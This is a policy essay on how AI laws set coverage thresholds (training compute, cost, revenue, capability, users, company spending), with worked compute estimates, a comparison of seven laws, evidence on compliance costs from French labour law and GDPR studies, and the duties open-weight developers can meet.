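A good threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A company should be able to tell whether its model crosses the threshold before release, while precautions can still help. The threshold should also be hard to game and should spare small developers, for whom the paperwork is most burdensome. These aims conflict. Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure risk, but it comes late. Revenue is easy to check and spares small companies, but it is a poor measure of danger.

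Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of development (including training compute), the model itself (its score on a test) or its impact (its number of users). All four kinds have precedents. American workplace rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping, and an American safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

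They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect startups can exempt companies with few employees or low revenue. One that is worried about cyberattacks would do better to look at how well models find software vulnerabilities.

Practical problems then narrow the choice. One is what the California report calls determination time, the point at which anyone can know the quantity being measured. User numbers, for instance, are available only after release, too late for a company to follow a rule about handling training data. People also have to agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders have to be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

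### Estimating training compute

For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a good estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses on each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. To process one token, the model multiplies by each active weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

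| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Invented model B | 600 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Model A would face the EU's strictest duties but none under the American laws that set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is close to Model A's total.

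Using a model's total parameters in the formula instead of its active ones can put the model on the wrong side of a threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Someone who put the larger number into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was well over the European threshold.

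Model B is only 8% above the American threshold. If its developer used 27 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, the total would fall to 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and the model would probably be almost as good.

An outsider who knows nothing about a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second and therefore 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Chips run well below full speed in real training runs, so the estimate has to be lower than this maximum.

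### For and against compute

Heim and Koessler think compute is the best first filter. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, including in dangerous ways. More capable models also attract more users, who have more to lose if the model fails.

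Compute is also easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also spares small developers without a separate exemption. In 2024, Belfield expected compliance to cost the few companies able to afford frontier training runs only a small fraction of their development spending.

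In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a company that crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results then help determine which safeguards it needs. They don't claim that compute measures danger precisely. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that if the threshold only triggers registration, a company included by mistake merely does some unnecessary paperwork.

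The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private training data, appear in models far below either figure. She also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

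However, the estimate also depends on the amount of training text, and Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, so the example still holds. But it shows only that compute is an imperfect guide, which Heim and Koessler accept.

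Hooker's more damaging argument is that researchers have a poor record of forecasting when a particular skill will appear, although they can forecast a model's average error from its compute fairly well. Nobody can therefore show that a threshold is in the right place for hacking or biology. She would replace the fixed number with one that moves with each year's models, and would combine several measures into an index of risk. With a moving threshold, however, a company planning a training run could not be sure whether the law would cover it, because that would depend partly on what its competitors released.

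### How compute thresholds have held up

Both papers date from the middle of 2024, and several later developments have favoured Hooker.

Algorithms have kept improving, so developers need less compute for the same result. If the compute needed halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over three years. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A fixed threshold therefore misses small models that have become dangerous and covers large ones that have become ordinary. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Heim and Koessler foresaw this problem and said regulators should update the threshold,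 but that helps only if the law makes updating easy.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its results improve with the computing power it uses on each question, which a measure of training compute leaves out. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below even 10^25 operations.

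*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing at the time of use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it, though a model of GPT-4's generation could probably not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing power per question. Legislators can't easily fix the threshold by adding this computing to the total, because coverage would then depend on how each customer used the model. The same model might be exempt when it answered in two seconds and covered when it worked all night. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds in September 2026 and found that none attached a duty to the computing a model uses when it answers.

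The same change has weakened one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted to count only the compute used in the first and largest stage of training, since later stages usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers were putting the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. The EU made the safer choice by also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, in a recital to its AI Act.

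Counting everything still doesn't solve the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could come close to its teacher's abilities while staying below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose model B generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per active weight for each token, this takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total is 2.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the European threshold.

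New York's legislators tried to close this gap in an early version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. They later removed the provision. CSIS thinks they probably realised that a rule about distillation would not cover other ways developers might find to make small, powerful models.

Enforcement also depends largely on what companies report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical means of checking a developer's compute figure. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer has used, but they don't cover a developer that owns its data centres, and no single provider sees all of a training run split between several. Counters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months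 to four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and about four more years to spread widely enough. The European Commission can at least investigate a suspicious figure. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Even an honest company has to decide what to count toward a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include a training run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that turned out to add nothing. For a model at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the answer could determine whether the law applies. Two states might also answer differently, so that only one of them covered the model.

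Compute is still a good enough trigger for a duty to notify the government or publish a framework, which is roughly how Heim and Koessler meant it to be used. But it is too crude to be the only test for who needs a licence. The California report also recommends against relying on compute alone.

### Other things to measure

**Training cost.** SB 1047 covered a model only if training it used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition after critics pointed out that cheaper chips would soon bring many ordinary models over the compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of just over 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered it. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $69 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

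The condition therefore keeps the number of covered models down, but it also exempts models that are no less dangerous than before. It is also hard to apply evenly, since one company may rent chips at the market price while another uses its own. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on its R1 model, but CSIS believes that the experiments leading up to it cost far more. A pending Michigan bill, HB 4668, addresses this by covering any model that cost over $5 million if the developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous year.

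California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies already track revenue for tax and accounting, so a regulator can check it easily. It is also a rough guide to which companies can afford to comply. However, a company near the limit has a reason to stay below it.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors but no product on sale has no revenue. The California report advises against general measures of company size because a relatively small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did. Such measures can also cover a large retailer or bank that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem by applying its revenue threshold only to companies that develop frontier models.

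**AI spending.** A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory with no product and leave out the bank. Research spending also includes everything a developer buys to improve its models, such as experiments and synthetic data that a compute count may miss. But it is hard to decide which spending counts, because at a company like Google the same engineers and chips may support both a frontier model and an advertising system.

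A rule can select models by their measured capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier system as one whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Because tests measure performance however the developer achieved it, this approach counts gains from distillation, better algorithms and long reasoning. Brundage and colleagues admit that cruder measures are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The number of systems their definition covers would also vary with the speed of progress, because many would beat the previous year's best after a fast year and very few after a slow one.

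A capability threshold needs separate tests for the worst risks, because a specialised biology model could score badly on general tests and still be dangerous. It also gives developers a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities, since finding one could bring them under the law. Legislators can reduce that problem by making the tests compulsory for every developer above a low compute threshold.

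**Number of users.** The EU may take into account whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion suits harms that come from many businesses depending on the same model, such as a fault that disrupts thousands of companies on the same day. It is much less useful for biological weapons, because one user is enough to cause the harm. User numbers are also available only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn them.

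The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk, and a scientific panel can alert it to candidates. The AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. This power addresses Newsom's objection that small models might be as dangerous as large ones, provided that the regulator finds out about them.

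California's legislators considered a weaker version for SB 53 but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported to them if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but bringing those developers under the rules would have required a new law. CSIS calls the Californian procedure slower but more democratic. After the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June, a power to single out one developer would be easier to defend if it came with published criteria and a right of appeal.

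### The thresholds in seven laws

Most of these laws combine a compute threshold with another measure. They differ mainly in whether the second measure adds models or removes them.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; separate reporting for large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
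| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk; about 10^23 for basic duties | Commission may designate smaller models | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million; separate test for fine-tuned models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
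| Illinois SB 315 | Follows the template shared with California and New York | Frameworks and audits for large developers only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | Decree adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | In force since January 2026 |

European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. A developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this threshold, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out, and may then argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. In California, the revenue condition can only exempt companies from the main duties, and no official can add a company that the thresholds miss.

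The number of models these laws cover is uncertain. In the newest count, from May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. An older Epoch AI list, from about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the CSIS count leaves out.

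The disagreement arises because developers keep the necessary numbers secret. Stanford HAI reports that the makers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and the size of their training data, the two quantities in the formula, so Epoch AI has to infer compute from other evidence, such as test scores. When it tried its score-based method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. The method also doesn't work for models that reason at length, which now include most of the best ones.

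CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is very unlikely, because the law applies to a company's actual training compute, whether or not anyone has published an estimate of it. The count of three models above 10^26 operations omits Anthropic's Mythos, for example, which had been announced a month earlier. The true number is almost certainly higher, perhaps much higher. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should eventually be more reliable than outside estimates because it will draw on what developers have to report.

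### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to define a dangerous model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. Such a definition is still hard to write. Theirs refers to reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could dispute what that means.

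Their main argument is that many risks do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government then steals, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, on a task that none could manage alone. A law about individual models does little to address these risks, whereas a law about the company can require it to guard its secrets and vet its staff.

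An entity-based rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain their models and connect them to new software, so if a company must file a report with each new model, someone has to decide which changes matter. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and file an extra report before a major change.

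They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial companies as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one at a time because they don't change after sale. AI models are more like financial products in this respect. The set of leading companies also changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

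A developer could try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and employment law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be easy to spot in AI, where they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

The approach is weakest where a small company has a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their rule may not be enough by itself if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest a second entity-based rule if only a few such companies exist, and more investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks.

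Suppose a company with 40 employees trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic data. That takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The company has no revenue and spends $30 million a year, so it would also fall outside the size tests in SB 53 and in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. A capability test would identify the model if somebody ran one, and the EU might be able to designate it as a systemic-risk model if it were general enough to count as general-purpose AI.

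Executive Order 14110 would have covered it automatically, because it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A threshold for one field can be that low without affecting the makers of ordinary chatbots, but it would also cover university laboratories that design harmless proteins. A threshold this low is therefore easier to justify for a short notification or a compulsory safety test than for the full set of duties that a company like OpenAI has to meet.

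## Estimating compliance costs and their effect on competition

A company with 40 employees could file a short notification in a day. It would probably have to hire people to write a safety framework, report incidents and prepare for an audit, and their salaries would be only part of the cost.

### What companies pay for

Staff, documentation and audits are the most visible compliance costs. A developer pays people to run the required tests, keep records and answer the regulator's questions. If it needs an audit, it also pays the auditor and loses the time its engineers spend explaining their work.

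Delay can cost a developer far more than compliance itself. In the earlier example of a compulsory government test before release, the developer spent $2 million on compliance and lost $18 million in sales during the wait. The loss is smaller if customers keep paying for the old model.

Uncertainty about what the law requires also adds to companies' costs. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, many European startups did not know whether they needed a user's consent or could rely on a looser test called "legitimate interest". They also depended on large platforms, several of which announced their own plans only around the deadline. A startup facing this uncertainty can pay for legal advice, do more than the law requires or delay its product. Conflicting laws have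 a similar effect. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

The hardest cost of regulation to measure is the loss of products that it deters companies from building. This loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts, so researchers have to infer it by comparing the number of new products or investments before and after a law.

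How these costs affect competition depends on whether they grow with the company. Writing a safety framework takes about the same effort for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so it is largely a fixed cost. Handling incidents takes more work as the number of users rises, and a delay costs more when sales are higher. These variable costs burden large and small companies more evenly than fixed costs do, although a delay is harder on a company with only one product because it has nothing else to sell in the meantime.

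Suppose a rule costs each developer a fixed $5 million a year plus 0.1% of revenue, and each would otherwise keep 20% of revenue as profit.

| Annual revenue | Fixed cost as a share of revenue | Fixed cost as a share of profit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.125% | $25 million |
| $500 million | 1% | 5% | $5.5 million |
| $50 million | 10% | 50% | $5.05 million |

The largest company pays about five times as much for compliance as the smallest, but it could recover the money with a tiny price increase. The smallest loses half its profit and would have to raise prices by about 10% to recover it, which would send customers to its larger rivals.

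Measuring compliance costs as a share of revenue can exaggerate the burden on an AI laboratory. A laboratory that earns $50 million a year may spend $1 billion of its investors' money on research and computing. A $5 million compliance cost would be 10% of its revenue but only 0.5% of that spending. The share of revenue is a better guide for a startup that funds itself from sales.

### The jump at an exemption line

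If the rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California's law do, the company earning $50 million would pay nothing. But a company just below the threshold would have to pay the full fixed cost once it grew past it. Leaving aside the variable cost, a company that makes $100 million in profit on $500 million in revenue would need $525 million in revenue to make the same profit under the rule. It might therefore turn down a $10 million contract that would add $2 million in profit before compliance costs but trigger $5 million in those costs.

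A company that grows by 5% a year takes a year to get from $500 million to $525 million. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year does it in less than a month, so it has little reason to hold its revenue below the threshold. Legislators can also reduce the jump in compliance costs at the threshold. For instance, they could require a framework at $250 million and an audit only at $1 billion, or give companies a year to comply after they cross the threshold.

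### French firms near 50 employees

French labour law provides some of the best evidence on how companies behave near a regulatory threshold. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below 50 employees.

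Researchers cannot estimate these costs just by comparing firms on either side of a size threshold, because firms partly choose their own size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, instead used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to model how large each firm would have grown without the rules. They found that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% assuming wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained, presumably because they escaped the duties and paid lower wages.

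*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines patents. An earlier draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2021). The share of firms that innovate generally rises with size but drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because firms near this threshold might differ in other ways, Aghion and colleagues also examined how firms responded when demand in their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

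They then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms innovating less, rather than from firms staying small. Only incremental patents declined. A firm that expected to pass 50 employees anyway had a reason to attempt an innovation big enough to take it well beyond that threshold. The finding that only incremental patents declined is not settled, because an earlier study of multinational companies in several countries found that job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation.

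Judging by the French evidence, some AI companies will probably respond to a legal threshold, possibly by developing fewer products, but the evidence gives little idea of how large the effect would be. A French firm's compliance costs keep rising with its payroll, whereas a safety framework costs much the same each year, so the framework should discourage growth less once a company is well past the threshold. There are also far fewer AI developers near $500 million in revenue than French firms near 50 employees, probably too few for a similar study.

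### What followed Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a small company could in theory be fined many times what it earns.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had attracted only 3.3% of usage on average, so few users would have missed them. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that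 reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the value consumers got from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) reply that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The number of apps in its store had fallen by more than 116,000 in one day in March, weeks before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues admit that they had no unaffected group for comparison. Within a year, 42.1% of apps by EU developers had gone, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. The law could explain losses worldwide, because it covers foreign apps with European users, but a worldwide clean-up by Google could also explain them.

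Google is less likely to have caused the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. A maturing market might explain part of the fall. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are more direct evidence of products lost to regulation than the app totals, though they cover only developers still in business.

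The study is most relevant to startups that build cheap products on top of existing AI models. It applies poorly to frontier developers, who are few and spend far more on each product. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data for advertising, which supplied just over two thirds of app revenue, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework adds a cost without taking away a source of income.

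**Website suppliers.** In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. Concentration among suppliers had risen by 17%, because websites were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook.

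Both figures had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year, except in advertising, where use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The recovery may be misleading, because the use of suppliers had been growing for a decade and might have ended the year higher without the law. Websites may also have returned to their earlier practices because European regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020.

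This kind of concentration could also arise in AI, and an exemption for small developers would not prevent it. A bank may prefer a well-known AI developer because it looks legally safer, even if a startup has no compliance costs of its own.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in technology startups in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied most on data.

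A relative figure can overstate the loss. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and ten moved across the Atlantic, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. Europe would then have 18% fewer deals than the United States, though it had lost only 10% of its own. The researchers found a similar effect when they compared Europe with other countries, which makes this less of a worry, but some of the money could have moved to those countries too.

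In their follow-up, Jia and colleagues compared deals led by American and European investors. American-led deals fell by 20.6%, and European-led deals fell by 13%, though the European drop was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, who presumably understood the law better. This fits the idea that uncertainty about the law contributed to the decline, and investors in AI startups could react the same way to a vague law. A clear revenue threshold would help because investors could at least tell when a startup would come under the rule.

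Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, warn against applying their results to other laws, since even the difference between asking users to opt in and letting them opt out can matter a great deal. They also note that each country may gain investment by keeping its own rules lax, even if all countries would be better off with strict ones. Lost investment is therefore only part of a law's effect, and none of these studies measured how much people gained from better privacy.

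### Estimates for the European AI Act

Cost estimates for AI laws are mostly forecasts. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest proposal then under discussion at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Even at the highest figure, compliance would add only $1.34 million to the cost of a $100 million model. But the organisation was arguing for stricter requirements than those in the negotiations, and it based the forecast on a draft that differs from the final act.

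Few companies have to meet the act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice expected them to apply to 5 to 15 developers at any time, according to the think tank interface. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought large companies could manage most of the hardest requirements in an earlier draft of the code (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

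The act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to much smaller companies. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance would cost about $600,000 per system at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. A startup with one such system and $2 million in annual revenue would spend 30% of a year's revenue at the start and 5% a year afterwards. The act's main danger to competition may therefore come from its rules for ordinary business software.

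In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to reduce these costs. Companies would get up to 16 months longer to comply with the high-risk rules, and smaller firms would have less to document, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that their core obligations would stay the same. The Commission said that late standards and guidance risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" of the act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that countries had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce it. Such delays can make a rule more expensive even if its text stays the same, because companies have to prepare before they know what will count as compliance.

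The European Commission (2025) expected its wider package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers rules on data and cybersecurity, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act costs.

### Estimates for American state laws

Hardly any compliance cost figures exist for the American laws on frontier models. The laws that passed mostly mirror existing industry practice, as CSIS observes, so they probably added little cost. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, calls the costs trivial for trillion-dollar companies and criticizes opponents for not trying to estimate them. The costs probably are trivial for Google, but the same duties may be more of a burden for a company with $600 million in revenue. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, and the audit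 fees should then provide some actual prices.

Business groups usually cite the costs of other kinds of AI law. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that a rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator will cost businesses over half a billion dollars. That rule covers companies that use AI in areas such as finance, health care and hiring. The Chamber also reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local laws, but its survey doesn't measure how much they have spent.

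The best-known figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $39 billion would come from cheaper professional services, on which the government spends roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA takes a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes that a single national rule would increase AI use by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion.

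The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. It calculates the gain for each year from 2026 and counts 17.3% of it as federal revenue. It then attributes all of this revenue to overriding state laws, as though AI would add nothing to the economy if those laws remained. CCIA itself claims only that adoption would probably slow significantly. If state laws reduced the gain by 5%, the lost tax revenue would be about $28 billion.

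The total also depends heavily on the choice of forecast. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put it at up to $269 billion. In the later version, CCIA assumed a smaller productivity gain for contractors, which cut the savings on services from $65 billion to $39 billion, but a different growth forecast raised the tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Neither version measures what companies spend on compliance.

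CCIA's better argument is Schruers's warning that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. If each of the 50 states required its own paperwork at $200,000 a year, a company would spend $10 million a year. That would be 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.05% for one that takes in $20 billion. The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because they exempt small developers and their wording is copied from one another, but other state AI laws may not.

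### Existing practice and trust

A rule costs a company only the additional spending it causes. If a developer already spends $4 million a year on testing and safety documents, a rule that requires $5 million of this work costs it $1 million, while a competitor that does none of it pays the full $5 million. A law that requires what the leading companies already do therefore costs them little and costs a newcomer more, at least once the newcomer outgrows any exemption. But the rule also removes the cost advantage that the competitor had gained over more careful companies by skipping the tests.

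Regulation can also bring in customers. A hospital might buy an AI system sooner if an outside auditor had checked the developer's safeguards. At a 20% profit margin, a company with $500 million in annual sales would recover a $5 million compliance cost if its sales rose by 5%. CSIS argues that good federal rules could increase trust in American technology abroad, but the resulting increase in sales is hard to estimate.

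The data protection law provides a little evidence that rules can bring benefits that offset part of their cost. Janßen and colleagues cite two studies in which companies lost some customers after the law took effect but gained enough value from the remaining ones to make up for the loss. Johnson and colleagues found that websites more than doubled their use of suppliers of privacy tools, so the law also created business for those suppliers.

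Trust may not help small companies, since websites unsure about the new law tended to stay with Google and Facebook. An audit could help a newcomer more than an established company, because customers know less about the newcomer, but only if the newcomer can afford the fee and customers believe the auditor.

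## Writing rules that open-weight developers can meet

Many of a company's safeguards stop working once it publishes its model's weights. When a model runs on the company's servers, the company can read users' requests, block dangerous ones, close a criminal's account and correct a fault for everyone at once. After publication, it can't see what people ask their own copies, recall those copies or stop people from changing them. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

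Before release, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can later train the refusals away. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this as relatively easy. Regulators can therefore require much more of an open-weight developer before release than afterwards.

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes |
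| Protect whistleblowers | Yes |
| Admit outside auditors or testers | Yes, though tests are most useful before release |
| Guard the weights against theft | Only until release |
| Report incidents | Partly, because it depends on others to tell it |
| Monitor users and block accounts | Only on its own service |
| Repair faults | Only by publishing a new version |
| Put permanent labels on the model's output | No, because users can remove the labelling step |
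| Shut down or recall the model | Only copies it controls |

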